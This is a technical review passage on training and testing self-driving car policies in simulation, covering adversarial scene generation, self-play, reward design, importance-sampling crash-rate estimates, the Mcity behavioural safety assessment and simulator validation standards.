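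Kim and Choi report that training on these scenes cut collisions by 31% in dangerous scenes based on Waymo's recordings, and that the cars completed more of their driving tasks. A crash is certain only if the car keeps to its recorded path. A policy in training can brake or swerve instead, but none of the five steps checks whether that would help.

### Alternating between attack and retraining

A fixed set of dangerous scenes becomes less useful as the policy learns to handle them. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, therefore generate new scenes after each round of training:

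1. The current policy drives through a batch of scenes with ordinary simulated traffic.
2. The system selects a few vehicles that repeatedly come close to colliding with others. A small language model rejects any that are parked, off the road or unlikely to cross the car's path.
3. A model trained on recorded traffic generates new paths for the selected vehicles. The system steers these paths towards a collision with strength η, while penalising departures from normal driving.
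4. The policy drives against these vehicles and trains on the results. The next round can use a higher η.

In scenes from nuScenes, a set of urban recordings, the generated traffic caused a collision in 60% of runs, and vehicles left the road in 0.14%. With the strongest earlier method, the traffic caused a collision in 51% of runs, and vehicles left the road in 3.3%.

Guo and colleagues then retrained a rule-based planner on the generated scenes. On the scenes used for tuning, its failures fell by 100% against mild attacks and 43% against stronger ones. On separate scenes they fell by 30% to 37.5%, so part of the improvement was specific to the tuning scenes. The test may also have been small, since a drop from ten failures to seven is exactly 30% and a drop from eight to five is exactly 37.5%.

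The paper specifies no reward function or crash penalty for the retraining, so readers can't tell how the planner was tuned to trade progress against safety. The planner's average acceleration fell by as much as 131% in unfamiliar scenes, and Guo and colleagues believe this shows that it became more conservative there. A drop of more than 100% is possible only if braking counts as negative acceleration, which makes the figure hard to interpret.

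### Self-play

In self-play, copies of one policy drive all the vehicles. Nobody has to design the dangerous encounters, because the copies get in each other's way, especially early in training when they drive badly.

In the largest published experiment, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*) trained a policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. That is more than three times the distance Waymo's fleet had driven without a driver by June 2026. Training took under ten days on one eight-processor machine and cost under $8,000, or less than $5 per million kilometres.

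The Gigaflow simulator runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users heading for random destinations. It represents vehicles as moving rectangles and gives the driving policy their positions and speeds instead of camera images. Training used no human driving data.

Each road user has its own randomly drawn reward weights, so some drive cautiously and others run red lights. The policy receives as input the weights of the road user it is controlling, but not those of other road users. The table lists the main reward terms, with v in metres per second.

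| Event | Points during training | Points in the cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | 1 | 1 |
| Collision at speed v | −α − 0.1v, with α between 0 and 3 | −3 − 0.1v |
| Leaving the road | between 0 and −3 | −3 |
| Crossing a stop line on red | between 0 and −1 | −1 |
| Exceeding a comfort limit, per step | between 0 and −0.1 | −0.05 |

Even in the cautious setting, the penalty for a crash at 20 m/s is only five points. For a trip with one destination and no waypoints, ignoring the smaller terms and discounting, the break-even crash rate is 1/(1 + 5), or one crash in six trips.

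The function allows just as much risk in overtaking the slow van. It discounts later rewards by 0.1% for every 0.3 seconds, so arriving 90 seconds later loses up to 0.26 points. If a crash loses five points plus the reward for reaching the destination, overtaking is worthwhile at a crash probability of up to about one in 23. A small reward for continuing to move offsets some of the benefit of arriving sooner, but even a tenth of that benefit would justify a risk of one in 230.

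The trained policy crashed far less often than this. In a long test with the cautious setting, it averaged more than three million kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres of human driving in the United States. As with Cornelisse and colleagues' policy, a low crash rate doesn't show how the car would weigh a small risk against a delay.

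The comparison with human drivers also favors the policy, because every other driver in that test was a cautious copy of the same policy and the simulator added no noise to the vehicles' movements. A fairer test used 44,097 eight-second scenes based on Waymo's recordings, with other vehicles following recorded routes at speeds set by a simple formula. The policy had 187 collisions, a rate of 0.43%, compared with 4.59% for the best earlier method.

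Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 187 collisions and judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault, or about one for every 20 hours of simulated driving. In most of the others, a simulated vehicle did something the car could not avoid, such as swerving into it, or the scene began with the car already overlapping another road user.

### Does self-play prepare a car for other drivers?

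A driving policy trained only among copies of itself may depend on how those copies drive. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained planners by self-play for 100 billion steps, using either a simple reward for reaching goals without crashing or a fuller one. It compared the planners' at-fault collisions among copies of themselves with those among vehicles that followed a simple speed formula, and found that more training alone didn't close the gap. It credits Gigaflow's random reward weights with solving much of this problem, because they make the copies drive differently from one another.

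Gigaflow also includes bad drivers. Up to 5% of its road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. The policy has to learn to avoid these drivers, though it isn't trained on their driving.

Human drivers are harder to imitate. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained by self-play may behave in ways people don't expect, and adds a reward for driving like a model of human traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues used half an hour of recordings for a similar purpose. The Gigaflow result may also be hard to repeat. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt that used another simulator and several changes to the training, and did not reach the same performance.

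### Adding cameras

A real car has to work from sensor data, and *Pictura* (2026) notes that hardly any on-board sensors could supply the exact information Gigaflow's policy receives. Photorealistic simulators can produce camera images, but they are too slow for self-play at Gigaflow's scale.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* gets round this by drawing road users as plain boxes. It trains a policy that drives from camera images in three stages:

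1. A small teacher policy trains by self-play on exact positions for 25 billion steps. Its collision penalty has the same formula and range as Gigaflow's, and a destination again earns one point.
2. A larger student policy drives all the vehicles using the simple images. The teacher computes a four-second path from each situation the student reaches, and the student learns to copy it.
3. The student's vision system trains on pairs of real photographs and matching box drawings, while the part that plans the path stays fixed.

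The student has no crash penalty of its own. It learns caution only by copying the teacher, and the training discards any teacher path that includes a collision. Copying takes much less training than reinforcement learning from images. In a comparison with a simpler network, it reached the same driving score in about 3,000 times fewer steps.

The student scored 38.5 in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained on human driving. In the hardest scenes, where other cars try to cause collisions, the student did worse, scoring 21.6 against 32.5. It often gave way and got stuck, while the imitation-trained car drove fast enough to escape. Across all scenes, the student's collisions averaged 4 miles per hour, against 12 for the imitation-trained car. *TerraTransfer++* found that HUGSIM scored the planned paths and not the paths driven, so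 the small difference in overall score is weak evidence that the student drives better.

Another problem is that the teacher's exact information can include things the student can't see. If a child is standing behind a parked van, the teacher may brake because it receives her position, but the student receives only a picture of the van. The student can't distinguish this van from one with nobody behind it, so it can't learn when to copy the braking.

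### Learned world models

A world model is a neural network trained on recorded driving to predict what the car's sensors will detect next. To train a policy inside one, the policy chooses an action based on the current images, the model generates the images that should follow, and the cycle repeats. The generated images can show weather, lighting and debris, which a simulation made of boxes leaves out.

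A world model learns from the same recordings that lack crashes. If the policy pulls out into a gap that no recorded driver would have accepted, the model has to extrapolate, and might generate an oncoming car that slows down or disappears. The policy would then learn that the overtake was safe. Scoring is also harder because generated images have no equivalent of the overlapping boxes that register a collision in a box simulator, so the developer needs a separate way to recognise a crash.

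Speed is the more immediate obstacle. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* cites five generative simulators, beginning with GAIA-1 in 2023, and groups them with photorealistic simulators, whose realism makes training far slower. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues thought that combining self-play with realistic sensor simulation would likely become feasible in the coming years, but would require much more computation.

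### How extra danger changes the objective

All of these methods can expose the car to danger more often than real roads do. Unless the developer corrects for this, the car learns a level of caution suited to the simulation.

Suppose a car passes one person on the pavement on each trip (all numbers here are invented). On real roads, one in every 100 million of these people steps into the road, and the car hits her unless it has already slowed down. The car loses one point for slowing down, which represents a delay of about three seconds, and 50 million points for hitting her. If it keeps its speed, it loses an average of 50 million/100 million, or half a point, per trip. That is less than the one point it loses by slowing down, so it should not slow down.

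To get enough collisions to learn from, the developer makes someone step out on one trip in ten in simulation. The car now loses an average of five million points if it keeps its speed, so the best policy is to brake for everyone on the pavement. On a real street with 200 people, this policy would make the car ten minutes late. The developer hasn't changed the reward function, but the effect is the same as multiplying the crash penalty by ten million.

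The usual correction weights each sample by the ratio of its real-world frequency to its frequency in training. Each trip with a jaywalker then counts for one ten-millionth as much, so the average loss returns to half a point and the car keeps its speed.

Some kinds of extra danger don't require this correction. For example, the developer could show more crowded pavements while letting people step out at the real rate. A sufficiently flexible policy would still keep its speed, because the best action in a scene depends on what is likely to happen next, not on how often the scene appears. The bias arises when people who step out look the same beforehand as those who don't, and the simulator makes too many of them step out. Adversarial traffic creates this bias because it changes what other drivers do next.

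Choosing which samples to train on after collecting them can have a similar effect. Gigaflow discards about 80% of its samples, keeping those in which an action turned out much better or worse than expected. This more than doubled training speed and produced a better policy. But a drawback too small to pass the threshold, such as a slight delay for each pedestrian, could disappear from training even if it added up over a trip. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* instead samples surprising moments more often and lists an importance weight of 0.85. In the usual form of this technique, a weight of 1 would fully correct for the extra sampling.

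A simulation can also leave out situations in which its reward function fails. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights to ten seconds because a policy trained on discounted reward tends to avoid waiting. At their discount rate, a ten-second wait reduces the value of all later reward by about 3%, and a two-minute wait reduces it by about a third. With lights this short, cars that were heavily penalised for running them never gained by doing so. The trained policy did wait at longer red lights in the benchmarks, but the reward function could still favour running them.

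### Should the developer correct the bias?

One argument for leaving the bias in is that published crash penalties are far too small. With a penalty of 14 and dangers that appear 10,000 times too often, a crash counts as much as it would with a penalty of 140,000. That is about the ratio of an average crash to an overtake in the earlier calculation based on the value of a statistical life. The correct weights are also uncertain, because nobody knows exactly how often people step out. If the developer has to guess, it is better to guess too high, since wasting time is less harmful than hitting people.

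Extra danger in training doesn't always make a policy slow. Gigaflow's policy trained among erratic simulated drivers, yet it covered about 7% more distance than the human drivers in the Waymo scenes. Much of what a car learns from simulated danger also involves no trade-off. For example, braking is right when a child is in the road, however rarely that happens.

The argument for correcting the bias is that the bias raises the penalty for some crashes more than others. Suppose that, per million encounters, braking whenever a neighbouring car might cut in prevents one collision but causes five rear-end collisions. If the simulator produces cut-in collisions 1,000 times too often and rear-end collisions at their true rate, braking appears to prevent 1,000 collisions for every five it causes. The car therefore learns to brake, which increases real crashes.

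An adversarial generator makes this worse because it concentrates on whichever attacks currently succeed. When Guo and colleagues change the attacks each round, they also change the effective penalty for each type of crash, without anyone choosing it.

The case for correction is stronger wherever avoiding one danger creates another, because the bias can then cause deaths as well as delays. Rough weights are better than none if they roughly match the relative frequency of the competing dangers. A developer who wants more caution can set a larger crash penalty, which makes the choice explicit and applies to every type of crash. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' method makes this easier because the crash penalty is an input to the policy, so the developer can change it after training, within the range used in training. Changing the penalty doesn't correct the frequency of each danger, however.

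### Could anyone have avoided the crash?

An algorithm can't learn what to do in the final moments before a crash that no action could prevent, because every choice leads to the same penalty. But it may still learn to avoid getting into that position. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, two metres in front of a car travelling at 10 m/s. A car that responds in 0.2 seconds reaches her before it starts to brake. With braking of 8 m/s², it could have stopped in time only from about 4.3 m/s, or 10 miles per hour. If this happens often enough in training, the car will learn to pass every parked van at that speed.

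Unavoidable crashes can be common in simulation. Gigaflow's developers classified about 97% of the collisions in its Waymo test as unavoidable. In another benchmark, they attributed 20% of the policy's infractions to pedestrians and cyclists who darted into the road without reacting to the car, and warned that preventing these infractions would require extreme overfitting to that one situation.

Physical checks remove some implausible dangers. When Guo and colleagues steered traffic towards collisions without their feasibility term, 88% of runs ended in a collision, at an average impact speed of 17 m/s, and vehicles left the road in 1.4%. With the term, the collision rate fell to 51%, the impact speed to 2 m/s and the off-road rate to 0.1%. But these checks apply to the attacking vehicles, and a feasible attack can still be impossible to avoid.

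The generator built by Xiao and colleagues also accounts for responsibility by aiming for collisions that a careful reference driver would have avoided. Its share of such collisions was about twice that of the best outside method they tested, and only 0.04% of the generated motion was physically infeasible. When they used the generator in other settings without retraining it, the share fell from 88.7% in city traffic to 76.4% on Chinese highways and 57.5% at German roundabouts. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a reference driver who can only brake has fewer ways out of a conflict on a curved approach.

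The method was built for testing, where it makes sense to count only failures the car should have avoided. Used to filter training scenes, it could remove useful ones. It would discard crashes that an automated car could avoid by swerving or by responding faster than a person. It could also discard scenes like the Waymo collision outside a school, if the reference driver takes over only when the child appears. Such scenes are valuable in training because the car can learn from them to slow down beforehand.

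For training, it seems better to remove only physically impossible scenes, such as those that begin with two vehicles overlapping, and to weight the rest by how often they occur in each kind of place. Children would then run out from behind parked cars often enough in scenes near schools for the car to learn to slow down there, but not so often elsewhere that it learns to crawl past every parked van.

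## Estimating crash rates in simulation and trusting the result

After training a policy, the developer must estimate how often it crashes. A simulator suits this job because the developer can repeat the whole test whenever the software changes, which is impractical on public roads. How often dangerous situations occur in the simulator matters even more in testing than in training. A policy can learn to brake for a child from scenes far more dangerous than real streets, but its crash rate in those scenes can't be used to estimate its crash rate on real streets until the developer corrects for the extra danger.

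### Counting crashes and weighting them

Let p be the probability of a crash per run. The simplest way to estimate p is to simulate n runs of ordinary traffic and divide the number of crashes by n. The standard error of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 1/√(np) as a fraction of p when p is small. For a relative standard error of 10%, np must be about 100, so the test needs about 100/p runs and will produce about 100 crashes on average. If p is one in a million, that is 100 million runs.

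Importance sampling simulates dangerous events more often than they occur and weights the results back to their true frequency. Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in natural traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. Let c(x) be 1 if the car crashes in that scenario and 0 if it doesn't. Then

p = Σ P(x)·c(x) = Σ q(x)·[P(x)/q(x)]·c(x).

The first sum is the average of c(x) over natural traffic. The second equals the first but averages over the test traffic, with each crash multiplied by the weight w(x) = P(x)/q(x). A developer can therefore estimate the crash rate by drawing n scenarios from q, adding up the weights of those that end in a crash, and dividing by n. This works only if q(x) is above zero for every scenario in which the car could crash.

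Suppose p is 10⁻⁶, and the developer finds a test distribution in which 1% of runs end in a crash, each with a weight of 10⁻⁴. The weighted average is 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶, which equals p. In 10,000 runs there are about 100 crashes, so the standard error is again 10% of the estimate. Without the new test distribution, the same precision would take 100 million runs.

The example assumes that every crash has the same weight, but real weights vary. A run's weight is the product of one ratio per step, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. Suppose the developer also makes a driver three lanes away more likely to change lanes, raising the chance from 1% to 10% at each of 100 steps. This doesn't affect the crashes, but the weights must still correct for it. Each step multiplies the average squared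 weight by 0.01²/0.1 + 0.99²/0.9, or 1.09. Over 100 steps, that multiplies it by about 5,500, so the test needs about 55 million runs instead of 10,000.

The variance of importance sampling can therefore grow exponentially with the number of variables. According to Liu and Feng, this growth has limited many testing methods to short scenes with few moving road users. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) addresses the problem by changing the natural traffic only at selected moments. An unchanged step has a ratio of 1, so it adds no noise.

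### A confident wrong answer

Suppose half of the policy's crashes happen when another car cuts in and half when another driver runs a red light, so each kind has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per run. The developer thinks only of cut-ins, so the test raises the rate of cut-in crashes to 1% of runs, each with a weight of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and leaves red-light running at its natural frequency.

After 10,000 runs, the developer has seen about 100 cut-in crashes and, with 99.5% probability, no red-light crash. The estimate is then 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the true rate, and its 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 6 × 10⁻⁷ excludes the true rate. In the other 0.5% of tests, a red-light crash occurs with a weight of about 1, which raises the estimate to about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times too high. The method is unbiased, but this means only that the average estimate over many such tests is correct, and a developer normally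 runs one test and gets the low estimate.

This mistake is hard to avoid because the developer has to choose q before knowing how the car fails. Developers usually base q on a surrogate, a stand-in model of the car that predicts which scenarios are dangerous. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, warn that scenarios chosen this way are often a poor match for the real system. Their test draws a share ε of its scenarios from natural traffic and the rest from those the surrogate predicts are dangerous, and updates the surrogate as results come in.

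With this mixture, no weight can exceed 1/ε, and every possible failure can still be sampled. The complete coverage of failures that Yang and colleagues say it guarantees holds only for an unlimited number of runs. If ε is 10% and the surrogate has missed the red-light crashes, they will turn up about once in 20 million runs. Updating the surrogate doesn't help until one appears, because there is no example to learn from. A developer can get some warning sooner by repeating the test with a distribution built on different assumptions and checking whether the two estimates agree.

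### Dense reinforcement learning

Nobody can write a good test distribution by hand for a city street with dozens of road users. Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues trained a neural network to produce one, and published the method in Nature in 2023 as *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. The network controls the background vehicles, not the car under test. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes a closely related version of the training:

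1. A surrogate estimates, for each moment of a simulated drive, the chance that the moves open to a background vehicle will lead to a crash. If that chance is zero, the moment is uncritical.
2. The method deletes the uncritical moments and joins up the critical ones on either side, so a drive of several hundred steps may shrink to a handful.
3. Training starts from critical moments. When a drive ends in a crash, the reward passes back along the shortened chain.
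4. From these rewards, the network learns when a background vehicle should do something dangerous and what it should do.

The deletions keep the reward from passing back through hundreds of decisions unrelated to the crash. Liu and Feng argue that their theorem on critical events applies well here, because a background vehicle on an uneventful stretch of road learns nothing about how to cause a crash. The argument is less plausible for training the car's own policy, since the car also has to learn to make progress on uneventful roads.

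The team then tested a real car among virtual vehicles on two closed tracks in Michigan: a highway track at the American Center for Mobility and Mcity, a mock town in Ann Arbor. The car ran Autoware, an open-source driving system. *Development of an Integrated Augmented Reality Testing Environment* (Liu, 2023) describes such a system at the highway track. The system sends the real car's position to the simulator, where the virtual drivers respond to it, and adds their vehicles to the images from the car's camera. The car brakes and steers on a real road surface, but colliding with a virtual vehicle causes no damage.

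The method needed between 1,000 and 100,000 times fewer tests than testing with natural traffic for the same precision. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports a 99.99% reduction in test miles, a factor of 10,000, as in the worked example. The method reduces the testing needed to measure how often the car crashes among these virtual drivers, but it doesn't show how closely they resemble real ones.

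The surrogate is also a weak point because it may lack a fault that the car has, such as swerving at certain shadows on an empty road. The method would class those moments as uncritical, so the test would reveal the fault no faster than ordinary driving does.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first applied to aircraft collision-avoidance systems, also trains an adversary by reinforcement learning, but its purpose is to find the most likely way for the car to crash. The adversary chooses disturbances, such as another driver's move or a sensor error. It receives a bonus if the car crashes and a penalty of −log P(disturbance) at every step, which is larger for less probable disturbances. The penalties add up to the negative log probability of the whole sequence, so the sequence with the highest score is the most likely one that ends in a crash.

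This helps an engineer decide what to fix first, but it doesn't give a crash rate. Suppose policy A can fail in only one way, with a probability of 10⁻⁷ per trip, and policy B can fail in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of 10⁻⁸. B crashes 100 times as often as A, but it would look safer if we compared only the likeliest failure of each policy, because B's is a tenth as probable as A's.

A search that finds no crash isn't good evidence of safety either, because the search may have been poor. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) repeated an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learning looked for violations of several safety requirements at once, and found that it did about as well as random testing. One reason was that the algorithm earned high rewards for requirements that were almost impossible to violate. Another was that it treated similar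 situations as unrelated, so it could not build on what it had already tried.

### The 2026 behavioural safety assessment

Henry Liu's group has since combined importance sampling with something like a driving test to create a procedure that outsiders could apply to any automated car. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, published in October. A May 2025 version of the paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, already describes the crash-rate experiment and its roughly 3,500 simulated laps.

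The first part, the Behavioral Competency Test, covers 14 skills. For cut-ins, Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 real examples and sorted possible test cases by how hard the car would have to brake. A case counts as high-risk if fewer than 1% of the human drivers braked that hard. They leave out trivial and impossible cases, run each remaining case three times, and fail the car on a skill if it collides even once.

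Autoware passed six of the 14 skills and failed the other eight. The six were responding to a cut-in, following another car, responding to a vehicle that drifts over from the next lane, stopping for a pedestrian at a crosswalk, passing a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane, and obeying a traffic light.

| Skill failed | Test cases | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
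| Responding to an oncoming vehicle that drifts into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Responding to a left-turning vehicle | 99 | 56% |
| Responding to a vehicle merging into a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Responding to a right-turning vehicle | 72 | 3% |
| Turning left across traffic | 91 | 3% |

The test deliberately favours hard cases, so these percentages aren't crash rates. The car never crashed in the cut-in cases, but it overreacted 81% of the time, and unexpectedly hard braking can cause a rear-end collision.

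Liu and colleagues choose the number of cases so that a pass gives 95% confidence in the skill. That figure depends on the assumption that a car that passes one case will pass similar ones, and their calculation sets the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. One of their own findings suggests that this assumption may not hold. At a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes replanned its path around an entering vehicle and then got stuck, but only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position.

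The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates a crash rate, so its simulated drivers must crash about as often as real ones. Recorded driving contains too few crashes to copy, so Liu and colleagues add human error. At every step, each simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. Liu and colleagues then compare the rate of each type of crash with real statistics and scale the errors that cause it. If the simulator produces two rear-end crashes for every three in reality, they might raise the chance of overlooking the car ahead by half. They repeat this until the simulated mix of crashes matches the real one.

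The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan records. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the simulator is realistic. But they tuned the drivers' errors to reproduce real crash frequencies, so the match mainly confirms that the tuning worked.

During the test, one background vehicle at a time may become dangerous. The system scores each possible move by multiplying its probability in natural driving by the chance that it causes a crash. An abrupt cut-in with a probability of one in 100,000 and a one-in-ten chance of a crash scores 10⁻⁶. A gentle cut-in with a probability of one in 1,000 and a one-in-10,000 chance of a crash scores 10⁻⁷, so the abrupt one scores higher despite being much rarer. The crash chances come from a model of human driving that stands in for the car, so the warning about surrogates applies.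 Liu and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as a weighted average of natural driving and these scores. Their printed formula omits the natural part and multiplies the scores by 3,000, so its probabilities don't add up to 1 and it can't be the distribution they used.

In simulation, Autoware crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The count includes bumps at under 5 miles per hour, many of which people wouldn't report to the police, but unreported crashes can't account for a factor of 1,000. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's.

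The result is also an easy test of the method. At Autoware's crash rate, plain sampling would reach a 10% error in about 33,000 simulated miles. For a car as safe as a human driver, it would take about 33 million, so importance sampling needs to be shown to work at that lower crash rate.

The laps revealed faults that nobody had been looking for. Autoware's developers fixed the roundabout fault after hearing about it. Another fault made the car stop during a left turn on a green light, because its software predicted that a vehicle facing a red light would keep going. The car also relied too much on its right of way. It didn't slow down for an aggressive driver about to enter a roundabout until that driver was already in its path, which led to several crashes. Other drivers' errors caused these crashes, but a safety objective that counts injuries would still penalise the car for them.

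Liu and colleagues also tested real cars on the Mcity track. A Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software faced a dummy car turning left and a dummy child crossing the road, both on low robotic platforms that a car can drive over. The Tesla passed all ten cases, at about 20 miles per hour. Even if those ten were a random sample of such situations, its failure rate could be as high as 26%. A Lincoln running Autoware drove laps among virtual traffic and crashed in various ways, as Autoware had in simulation.

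### A simulator that was right for the last policy

In both the simulated and the track tests of Autoware, Liu and colleagues bypassed its perception and gave it the exact positions of other road users. A crash rate from these tests leaves out every crash in which the car would have failed to see something. More realistic sensor simulation could reduce that gap, but the behaviour of other people is harder to check. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye argue that even excellent agreement with the road may not last:

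1. A developer runs a policy π on the road and in the simulator, and the two crash probabilities differ by less than 10⁻⁹.
2. The developer replaces π with a new policy, π′.
3. With a probability of 10⁻⁸, π′ does something odd that confuses human drivers and leads to a crash.
4. Because π never did this, the simulator can lack the drivers' confusion and still match the road perfectly for π.
5. For π′, the simulated crash probability is therefore too low by 10⁻⁸, at least ten times the error in step 1.

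They conclude that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy itself.

The example proves that a match for one policy doesn't guarantee a match for the next. But the conclusion is stronger than the example supports, because it depends on the developer knowing nothing about how the two policies differ. The simulator may lack the human reaction in step 4, but it contains the car's odd action. A developer can search simulated drives for actions that π′ takes and π never took, then prohibit them or study how people respond to them. An action with a probability of 10⁻⁸ is hard to find by plain sampling, but the search methods described above are designed for events that rare. The developer still can't assume that the match for π extends to the new actions.

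Confirming that simulated and real crash rates agree to within one in a billion would take billions of hours of real driving, so no developer has a simulator validated to that standard for even one driving policy.

### Checking the simulator against the road

The most direct check is to match simulated runs to real ones. After a real drive, the developer starts the simulator in the same situation, lets the same software drive, and compares the speeds, gaps and braking in the two runs. Repeating this with each new policy partly answers Mobileye's objection, because the comparison then includes the new policy's actions. But it covers only what happens on ordinary drives. Track tests with virtual traffic are a weaker check. They use the same simulated drivers as the simulation, so agreement between the two supports the model of the car's brakes and steering but not the model of the people around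 it.

Matched pairs also let a developer combine a few road tests with many simulated ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car brakes hard in 2.0% of 100,000 simulated left turns. It brakes hard in 3.0% of 1,000 real left turns, but in only 2.2% of simulated copies of those same turns. The simulated rate is 0.8 percentage points too low where the developer can check it, and adding that difference to the 2.0% gives a corrected estimate of 2.8%.

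The correction removes the simulator's average error even if the simulator is poor, but a good simulator makes the result more precise. Suppose the real turn and its copy disagree in only 12 of the 1,000 pairs, with hard braking only on the road in 10 and only in the copy in two. The standard error is then 0.35 percentage points, compared with 0.54 for the real turns alone. Getting the same precision from real turns alone would take about 2.4 times as many of them.

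The method barely improves estimates of crash rates. If none of the 1,000 real turns or their simulated copies ends in a crash, the correction is zero and the combined estimate equals the simulator's. A developer can use the method to correct near-miss rates, but still needs evidence that near misses predict crashes.

The remaining approach is to bound the error. Let η be the largest difference between simulator and road in the probability of any event during a drive. The two crash probabilities can differ by at most η. Small errors accumulate, so if the simulated drivers' choices are off by up to δ at each of T steps, η can be as large as T × δ. To guarantee that η stays below one in a million over 1,000 steps, δ has to be below one in a billion, which no set of recordings could confirm.

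A bound on ratios is more practical. If no scenario is more than k times as common on the road as in the simulator, the importance-sampling formula gives

p(road) ≤ k × p(simulator).

With a simulated crash probability of 10⁻⁸ and k = 10, the true probability is at most 10⁻⁷. Mobileye's confused drivers don't appear in the simulator, so no value of k is large enough to account for them. The developer therefore has to give even strange reactions some probability in the simulator, as Liu and colleagues do with lapses of attention. Choosing k still takes judgement, because the rarest reactions have the least data.

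### Whether the simulated people are realistic

Simulated drivers can match real ones on average and still produce far too few crashes. Suppose that in real traffic, the gap between a car in a roundabout and one about to enter follows a normal distribution with a mean of 12 metres and a standard deviation of 3 metres, and a gap below zero means a collision. Collisions then happen about 32 times in a million. If the simulated gaps have the same mean but a standard deviation of 2.5 metres, collisions happen about 0.8 times in a million, so the simulated crash rate is 40 times too low.

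*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* uses a similar roundabout to argue that realistic simulated traffic must reproduce the whole distribution of speeds and distances. Liu adds that errors grow as a simulation runs, because each step starts from the slightly wrong positions left by the last. Standard traffic models respond to the car, unlike replayed recordings, but he points out that engineers designed them to reproduce flow and congestion, not near misses.

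His alternative for highways takes the distribution of human choices directly from recordings, using one model for driving on an open road, one for following another car and four for changing lanes. It then adjusts these models so that the speeds and gaps still match the data after a long simulation. As a further test, the later work at Mcity compares how often each type of crash occurs, and where.

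Passing such tests is necessary but doesn't answer Mobileye's objection, because the recordings show people driving among other people. People may drive differently around an automated car, for instance by pulling out in front of it because they expect it to brake. A company that runs a fleet can test for this with its own recordings, but only for the policies it has already put on the road.

### Likely futures and dangerous ones

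Learned world models don't require anyone to specify how people behave, but Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that their training favours likely or lifelike futures over those that matter for safety. When a car waits to turn left across traffic, the most likely future is a clear crossing. A pedestrian emerging from behind an obstacle is much less likely, but may determine whether the car can safely go. The model may leave her out, and any later calculation of risk will then miss her.

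The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, but a calculation supports the concern. Suppose the pedestrian emerges in one turn in 100,000, but the model generates her in only one turn in ten million. The estimated rate of crashes that depend on her will be 100 times too low. World models are commonly trained to minimize −log of the probability they gave to what actually happened. This error raises that loss by an average of only about 0.00004 per turn, so training does very little to correct it.

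Estimating a crash rate requires accurate probabilities for dangerous futures, whereas a planner may need to consider such a future whatever its exact probability. A world model that generated pedestrians too often would therefore also produce a wrong estimate, unless the developer reweighted them to correct for it. Ma and colleagues say that anyone who oversamples rare events in training must recalibrate the probabilities. They also observe that a model can generate a response to an action that no recorded driver took, but the recordings can't confirm that response, which is the same objection Mobileye raised.

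### A standard for virtual testing

Regulators now accept simulation as part of the evidence for a car's safety, so they need a way to judge the simulator. In November 2026, Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported that the International Organization for Standardization had released ISO/PAS 34506. The University of Warwick and Transport Canada led work on the standard, which provides a common method for qualifying a virtual test environment at three levels: how well it performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it.

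Two recent international rules, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, require manufacturers to combine virtual, track and road tests and to show that each test environment is credible and fit for purpose. According to Highways News, a manufacturer can use the new standard to support an application under Regulation 185, but must still meet the regulation's requirements.

Checking a simulator's performance and development can catch errors such as unrealistic braking or poorly documented traffic models. Mobileye's objection mainly concerns the third level, use, because a simulator can be accurate for one driving policy and misleading for another. To meet that objection, a manufacturer would have to gather new evidence for its simulator whenever a software update makes the car behave in new ways.

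## Learning from public roads without dangerous trials

However good a simulator is, evidence of how people respond to a new policy has to come from roads with people on them. Collecting it calls for safe exploration, which means gaining information from trials while keeping the risk of each trial below a limit. With p_max as the limit, a developer may try out policy π only if

P(p(π) > p_max, given the evidence so far) ≤ δ,

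where p(π) is the policy's crash probability per mile under whatever supervision it has, and δ is the tolerated chance of being wrong about it.

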